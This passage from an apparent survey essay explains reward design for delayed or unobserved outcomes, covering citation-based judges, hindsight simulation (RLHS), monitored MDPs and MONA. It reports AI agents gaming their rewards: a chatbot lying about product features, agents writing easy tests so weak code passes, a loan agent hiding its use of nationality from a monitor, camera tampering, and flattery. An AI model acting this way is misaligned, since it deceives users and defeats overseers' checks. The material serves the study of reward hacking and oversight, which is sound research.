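The surrogate worked for the first two policies, but optimisation then made it unreliable. The developer could not have predicted this from the earlier policies' data. They would have to follow some users of each new policy for the full two years, or at least look for early signs such as users dropping out.

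#### Citations as a sign of research value

Citations take years to accumulate and are a proxy for the value of research. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) trained judges on 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to predict from titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. Training raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter judge from 58.1% to 77.3%. A 30-billion-parameter judge reached 82.7%, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. The smaller judge was also right on 80.9% of pairs of papers published after the training period.

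Matching by date gives both papers the same time to collect citations, but it doesn't help a paper that the field is slow to appreciate. It is in the position of action B, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *ReviewGuard* (2026) presents a more direct reward for a model that rates papers from 1 to 10. For a rating $r$ and a later count of $c$ citations, the reward is

$$R = 10 - 1.8\,\big|r - \min(10,\,c/5)\big| + 4\cdot\mathbb{1}[c>150 \text{ and } r\ge 7].$$

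Suppose a paper has 10 citations when the developer counts them and eventually gets 50. The best rating is 2 under the early count and 10 under the later one. A reviewer that recognised the paper's importance and rated it 10 would receive a reward of −4.4 under the early count.

Tong and colleagues then used the 4-billion-parameter judge to train a 30-billion-parameter policy that proposes research ideas. The judge compares every pair of ideas in a group, and each idea's reward is its share of wins. Three other language models rated the trained policy's ideas above the original model's on 81.5% of prompts. The figure was 73.0% when the policy was trained with the same judge before it had learned from citations, so training the judge on citations accounts for only part of the improvement.

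Nobody carried out the ideas. The citation data came from completed research, but the policy writes only a title and abstract, so it can raise its predicted citations by making an idea sound important. A surrogate fails when a policy can raise it in this way without improving the outcome. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports consistent reward hacking and incomplete reasoning even when training a model only to predict which of two ideas will succeed. These problems continued until the researchers added an earlier stage of training on examples of reasoning.

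### Simulating the consequences before asking for a rating

A user's immediate rating is also a surrogate for the eventual outcome. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) still uses a rating but collects it later. After the user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, a language model simulates the consequences, and the evaluator learns about them before giving a rating.

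Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the relevant facts about the world, and $U$ the user's expected benefit. The user's foresight value and the simulated hindsight value are

$$V_{\text{fore}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hind}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_W}[U(s,z)].$$

The first uses the user's beliefs $b$, which the assistant can make too optimistic. The second uses the simulator's probabilities $P_W$, which the assistant can't influence if the simulator never sees the conversation. The assistant still affects $V_{\text{hind}}$ through the user's decision, so it gets a higher reward by helping the user choose well.

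Liang and colleagues also prove how far ahead the evaluator needs to see. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ and the discount factor is $\gamma$, stopping after $N$ steps changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

The same bound limits the error in $\Delta$, the difference in value between two outcomes, when an evaluator prefers the better one with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta)$, where $\beta$ measures how consistently they choose. With rewards from 0 to 1 and a discount of 0.9, the bound falls from 9 with no hindsight to 0.05 after 50 steps. With a discount of 0.99, it is still 36 after 100 steps, so slow consequences need a very long simulation. The bound covers only consequences after the simulation stops, not mistakes in the simulation itself.

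#### Results with simulated customers and real people

In the main experiment, a shopping chatbot has access to the features of three products, and the customer has to ask about them. The customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if they buy a product that doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid.

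A 70-billion-parameter Llama model served as the customer, the evaluator and the simulator. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 of its comparisons to train each chatbot. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained with PPO, with ratings rescaled from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
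| After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When trained on immediate feedback, the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Customers were almost perfectly satisfied but usually bought the wrong product. Direct Preference Optimization produced the same pattern, with a utility of −0.51 when training used immediate feedback and 0.18 when it used hindsight feedback. Experiments on restaurant recommendations and course advice also showed this pattern.

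Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, which had learned from the simulated customers. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
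| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have found no real difference between the chatbots. The effect was large, but the study used only ten shopping scenarios, with prepared replies and purchases that cost the participants nothing.

In a separate check on ten scenarios, the simulated customer always preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people, and its actions matched theirs 95% of the time. The agreement on shops is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about a quarter.

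#### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator gives the assistant no reason to deceive, because the simulator's errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the user. The result with the chatbot's own model supports this, since using a much weaker simulator reduced true utility only from 0.18 to 0.12.

However, the errors can still depend on what the assistant recommends. Suppose retraining as a programmer works out for 40% of users and retraining as a nurse for 55%, but the simulator is right about nursing and puts programming at 70%. The assistant will learn to recommend programming, and it can do so without being deceptive. This is a systematic error like those described earlier, so running more simulations would only reinforce it. The simulator in the shopping experiment had a table of product features to draw on, but there is no such table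 for career advice.

The simulation can also leave something out. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only a suitable model at $950, although another suitable one cost $770. The customer bought the $950 model and learned that it had the right racks, but did not learn that a cheaper one had them too. An evaluator shown all the products would catch this omission. When a chatbot advises real people, a developer could also compare the simulated outcomes with actual ones as they arrive, and correct the simulator where they differ.

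### Rewards that nobody observes

Sometimes no result ever arrives. In a monitored Markov decision process, a mathematical model of this situation, every action has a true reward, but a "monitor" determines whether the agent sees it. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a supervisor who leaves the room. The task and its rewards stay the same, but the agent no longer sees the rewards. Treating a missing reward as a score of zero would again confuse unobserved success with failure.

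The agent may have to give up some reward to see what it has earned. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), it can press a button that reveals the value of coins but reduces its reward. An agent that assumes unknown rewards are high takes the small coin nearby and never learns that the distant one is worth more. A personal assistant might similarly send a follow-up survey, which annoys the user a little but reveals whether the advice worked.

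A problem is solvable if the agent can see each reward in at least some circumstances. If even one reward is always hidden, no method can guarantee the best policy, because different worlds look the same to the agent, as they do when rewards are corrupted. In that case, Kazemipour and colleagues aim for the policy whose worst possible outcome is best. If one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure that the agent can never see, the agent takes the path to the gold because the third path might lead to a snake.

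Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm first explores actions whose rewards might become visible. It adds a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is how often the agent has seen the reward for an action. For a hidden reward, $N$ never grows, so the bonus alone would keep the agent trying forever. The algorithm therefore treats rewards it has never seen as the lowest possible, while a separate exploration rule ensures that it has looked for them enough. Kazemipour and colleagues prove that the algorithm gets close to the best worst-case policy after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof covers problems with a limited number of states, so it doesn't apply to open-ended conversation.

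Assuming the worst about unseen results would also teach a personal assistant to avoid advising users to see a lawyer or a therapist. A user who follows that advice may have no reason to come back, so its results would stay unknown. The assistant would learn to favour advice that keeps people talking to it.

Random follow-ups can make some of these unsolvable problems solvable. If the developer surveys a random 10% of users and half of them reply whatever the outcome, the developer has a 5% chance of learning the result of each piece of advice, whatever its kind. The developer can then divide the observed successes by $q = 0.05$, as in the correction for late successes. If satisfied users reply more often than dissatisfied ones, the estimate will be too high unless the developer can measure that difference and correct for it.

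At the other extreme, rewards are never observable. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) classes such processes as "hopeless". If the agent assumes the worst about every reward, all actions look equally bad. It can still learn how the world responds to its actions, but any preference among the results has to come from someone's judgement.

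## Rewarding each step by an overseer's forecast

If the result of a step will arrive too late or never, a developer can ask someone to judge the step before its consequences occur. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this even when a final score is available, because using that score to reward earlier steps can teach an agent to inflate it. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because later rewards are never used to train earlier steps. An overseer provides the foresight by estimating how much each step helps the rest of the task.

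### The two objectives

For an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA maximise different quantities:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Ordinary:}\quad & r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big] \\
\text{MONA:}\quad & r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t)
\end{aligned}$$

In the first line, $r$ is the reward for a step, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The expectation averages over the ways the policy and the environment might continue. An early action therefore gets credit for every high reward that tends to follow it.

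In the second line, $r^I$ is the immediate reward, such as the result of a test on that step. The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a reward model or an LLM judge, but its estimate must not use what happened after the action. Potential-based shaping also adds an estimate of future prospects, but it leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas MONA is designed to change it.

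Suppose a research agent writes the criteria for its report, then writes the report, and a judge scores the report against those criteria. The overseer reads the criteria before the report is written and finds it slightly odd that some are easy to meet, but doesn't see why this matters.

| | Demanding criteria | Easy criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's approval of the criteria | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Judge's score for the report | 0.5 | 0.9 |
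| True quality of the report | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary credit for the criteria | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| MONA credit for the criteria | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Subtracting the average gives the easy criteria an advantage of +0.15 in ordinary training and −0.05 in MONA. Ordinary training would favour the demanding criteria only if the overseer's approval were more than 0.4 higher for them than for the easy ones, enough to outweigh the inflated score. MONA would favour them if the overseer's approval were higher by any amount.

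MONA still rewards the second step with 0.9 when the criteria are easy. This makes similar reports more likely once the agent has easy criteria, but it does not directly reinforce writing easy criteria. It could still have some effect on how the agent writes criteria, because the same weights produce both steps.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. An agent has a "control incentive" over a quantity if changing that quantity could raise the reward it is optimising. Ordinary training gives the agent this incentive over every later state and reward, while MONA limits it to the current state, reward and approval. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

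### Experiments with identical rewards

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two objectives in three settings. Both agents received the same rewards for each step, so they differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to consider how much of the problem they covered. In ten runs, ordinary training produced tests that were correct but too easy, and code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA agents got a lower measured reward but did better on held-out tests. The starting point was artificial, since the researchers had told the model to program badly so that training could improve it.

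In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, who worked on MONA, said that a scorer that considered only correctness would reward easy tests about as much as thorough ones. He thinks the model that scored the tests did slightly favour thorough ones, but the team didn't run the experiment that would check this. If the overseer is indifferent, MONA doesn't push the agent towards either kind of test, so the agent's existing habits determine which kind it writes.

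The second setting used invented loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the rewritten text alone. In these data, cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. Over five runs, agents with ordinary training scored higher than is possible without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it. Their scores fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. The MONA agents scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and changing it didn't affect their scores.

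The monitor's penalty may not have taught the agent to hide the information. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and got similar results. They suspect that the model already avoided mentioning nationality before this training.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects the box, so an agent that obstructs the camera can score twice. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many future steps counted toward the reward in training, and longer horizons made tampering more likely. Adding noise to the overseer's estimates made the fully short-sighted agent less reliable, but some intermediate horizons still gave good performance without tampering.

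A fourth setting, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training produced no lasting reward hacking for MONA to prevent. The researchers expected the agents to learn to take turns winning at low prices, but the agents tried this only briefly before going back to competing.

Heath (2026) studied the grid further in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the original team's released PPO results, the agent tampered in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7% with ordinary training, while with MONA it never tampered and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures confirm the original contrast but don't come from a new full-length run.

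Heath then replaced the exact approval with a learned one. Two classifiers predicted whether an action belonged to intended behaviour or to tampering, and the difference between their predictions was used as the approval. The best agent trained this way never tampered, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had just one run. The result doesn't show that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely accomplishes anything has little chance to tamper.

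### What the overseer may look at

MONA depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues returned to the loan task and replaced the overseer's opinion of each summary with the result of a frozen model's decision. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model responded to that tone. This happened even though training was still short-sighted, because the approval now contained the later reward.

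They list six ways to produce approval, in what they conjecture is roughly decreasing order of safety, and leave testing that order to others.

| How the overseer values a step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well they could finish the task themselves | Rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | Misses benefits the overseer can't foresee |
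| Asks a prediction market or a research team | They may predict a high score without reporting a bad reason for it |
| Finishes the task personally, perhaps in a simulator | The agent can steer the overseer |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Uses the real final reward | Identical to ordinary training |

VinePPO, which values a step by sampling the policy's own continuations, is close to the fifth row. Even accurate estimates of this kind can pass an inflated score back to the step that made the inflation possible. Basing approval on them is the easiest way to make it more accurate, but doing so can also remove MONA's protection.

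### Earlier arguments for judging the process

Paul Christiano proposed this idea in 2014, before MONA, as an alternative to agents that pursue goals. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, that estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the one with the highest expected rating.

Christiano's best argument is that mistakes in approval should do less damage than mistakes in a goal. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and hide this from them. If an overseer rates actions carelessly, an agent guided by those ratings will only act carelessly, unless the overseer also approves of hiding the problem. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* gives the similar example of an agent that wouldn't lie to its supervisors because they wouldn't want it to. This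 assumes that the agent does what its supervisors would approve of on reflection, rather than whatever would trick them into approving.

Ought (2022), a research organisation, applied similar reasoning to machine learning more broadly. It contrasted systems that optimise a final result with systems that break a task into steps people can understand and supervise directly. Supervising the steps allows training on tasks whose outcomes aren't available, such as long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research, and leaves no outcome measure for the system to game.

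The second advantage disappears if the developer supervises the steps but also passes later rewards back to them. Lindner told Filan that "process supervision" once meant something close to MONA, but now usually means rewarding individual steps while still optimising their sum. RubricEM's stage scores are process supervision in the newer sense, since the plan also gets credit for the report's score. In the coding and loan experiments, ordinary training also rewarded each step, but this didn't prevent reward hacking.

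### Objections and replies

The most obvious drawback is that the agent can learn only plans that the overseer recognises as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. Filan is less sure, because the commentators began to understand the move once they had seen it. Lindner agrees that a team of experts who debated the move might have approved it.

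The main reply is that judging a plan is easier than inventing it. Suppose an expert would choose plan A and score 0.6 with it. If the agent proposes plan B and the expert correctly estimates that it would score 0.7, MONA trains the agent to choose B. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained on an expert's accurate estimates of this kind gets at least as much reward as the expert. Filan suggests measuring how far an agent can surpass its overseer this way by training a Go program on a strong amateur's evaluations.

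Lindner gives the example of research, where he often recognises a student's proposal as excellent although he wouldn't have thought of it. But experts comparing research proposals initially agreed only about 53% of the time, as an earlier section described. Even if judging proposals is easier than writing them, the judgments may be too unreliable to train on.

Filan also raises an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo. To judge the first paragraph of a book, the overseer has to imagine the rest. The overseer may correctly predict that the book will sell well but fail to notice that it will do so by manipulating its readers. Approval then rewards the first step of a manipulative plan, even though no later reward reaches that step. This happens only if the overseer foresees the sales, which earn the extra approval, but not the manipulation, which would make the overseer withhold it. Lindner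 thinks this combination is unlikely when a person thinks a plan through, but accepts that a prediction market could produce it.

An agent can also deceive the overseer within a single step, for example by flattery, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't address this. According to Lindner, training a chatbot on ratings of single replies is already close to MONA, so MONA would have offered little protection against the kind of flattery that OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a shorter step offers fewer ways to cheat and does less harm. They advise making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately, but too small to do unacceptable damage. Lindner imagines an overseer judging a research agent's approach after an hour of work instead of its result after a day.

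Performance may fall even when the overseer is good, because an agent that doesn't maximise the total measured reward will usually get less of it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. A compromise is to optimise real rewards over the next few steps and use approval for everything beyond them. Looking further ahead doesn't always help, though. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which an agent that considers one step earns 91, while one that considers two steps earns −91 because it pursues an early reward that leads to larger losses later. Approval also costs money, and Lindner thinks it probably costs more than the simpler training saves.

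### When the final reward is itself an opinion

In Go, the final result is a fact about who won, and ignoring it discards that fact. For a research report or a story, the final result is a judge's opinion, and ignoring it means relying on an earlier opinion instead. The later opinion is better informed because the judge can read the finished work, but the agent has also had more chances to influence it.

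Suppose plan A would produce a report 0.10 better than plan B's. An overseer who compares the plans in advance makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. A judge who compares the finished reports makes errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, but plan B inflates its report's score.

| Inflation from plan B | Overseer prefers A | Later judge prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 84% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 69% |
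| 0.15 | 69% | 31% |

These figures assume normally distributed errors. The overseer looks even better over many rollouts, because its errors in this example are random and average out, while the inflation remains. But a forecast can also have a consistent bias, for example towards conventional plans, and averaging wouldn't remove that.

Fiction makes forecasting harder. In the mystery from an earlier section, the opening clue made the unfinished story worse and improved it only once the twist was written. An overseer who read just the opening might penalise the clue. The agent could explain its plan for the ending. Farquhar and colleagues allow such explanations but warn that they give the agent another way to mislead the overseer within a single step.

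A developer who uses MONA for career advice loses almost nothing, because the true result usually isn't available for training. But the user's thumbs-up arrives right after the reply, so it would count as an immediate reward under MONA unless the developer removed it.

### Judging before or after the consequences

RLHS asks for a rating after simulated consequences, instead of rewarding each step by a forecast as MONA does. This gives the evaluator more information, whereas MONA removes the incentive to shape a later evaluation, and the two methods are open to different errors.

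| Situation | Forecast before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|
| A step helps in a way nobody foresaw | Misses the benefit | Gives credit |
| A promising step turns out badly | Gives credit | Withholds credit if the evaluator learns of the result |
| A step succeeds by luck | Mostly ignores the luck | Gives credit for it |
| A step makes later evaluation easier to inflate | Gives no extra credit unless the step looks good in itself | Gives credit unless the evaluator notices |
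| No result ever arrives | Still works | Needs a simulation |

Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight for very capable future models and would use other methods against deception within a step. They cite the loan experiment with the frozen model as an example of hindsight failing. That experiment is only partial evidence against RLHS, because its evaluator was a fixed score that rewarded the use of nationality. A person who saw the consequences might instead have objected to how the agent achieved them.

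Advance approval and predictions of long-term results can also be combined. Ought describes a system that considers only actions people approve of in advance, then uses a predictor of long-term results to choose among those that look about equally good. The predictor could still lead the system to choose a step that inflates the later score, but only if people had already approved that step.

Lindner told Filan in June 2025 that realistic demonstrations of MONA were still missing. A useful one would take a research agent that first selects sources and writes an outline, then writes a report, and train it in three ways. The first passes the report's score back to the outline. The other two use only a judge's score for the outline. In the second, that score is the judge's forecast before reading the report. In the third, the same judge rates the outline after reading the report and a check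 of its claims.

On half the tasks, the agent would also write the criteria for scoring its report, and on the other half the developer would set them. Experts who took no part in training would compare the reports against the user's original request, without knowing how each agent was trained. If experts truly preferred one method's reports 55% of the time, about 780 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Each method would also need several training runs.

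If MONA works for the reason its designers give, forecasts should do better than ratings after the fact when the agent writes the criteria, and worse when it doesn't. If ratings after the fact do better in both cases, the judge's extra information matters more than protection from the agent's influence, at least for agents as capable as the one tested.
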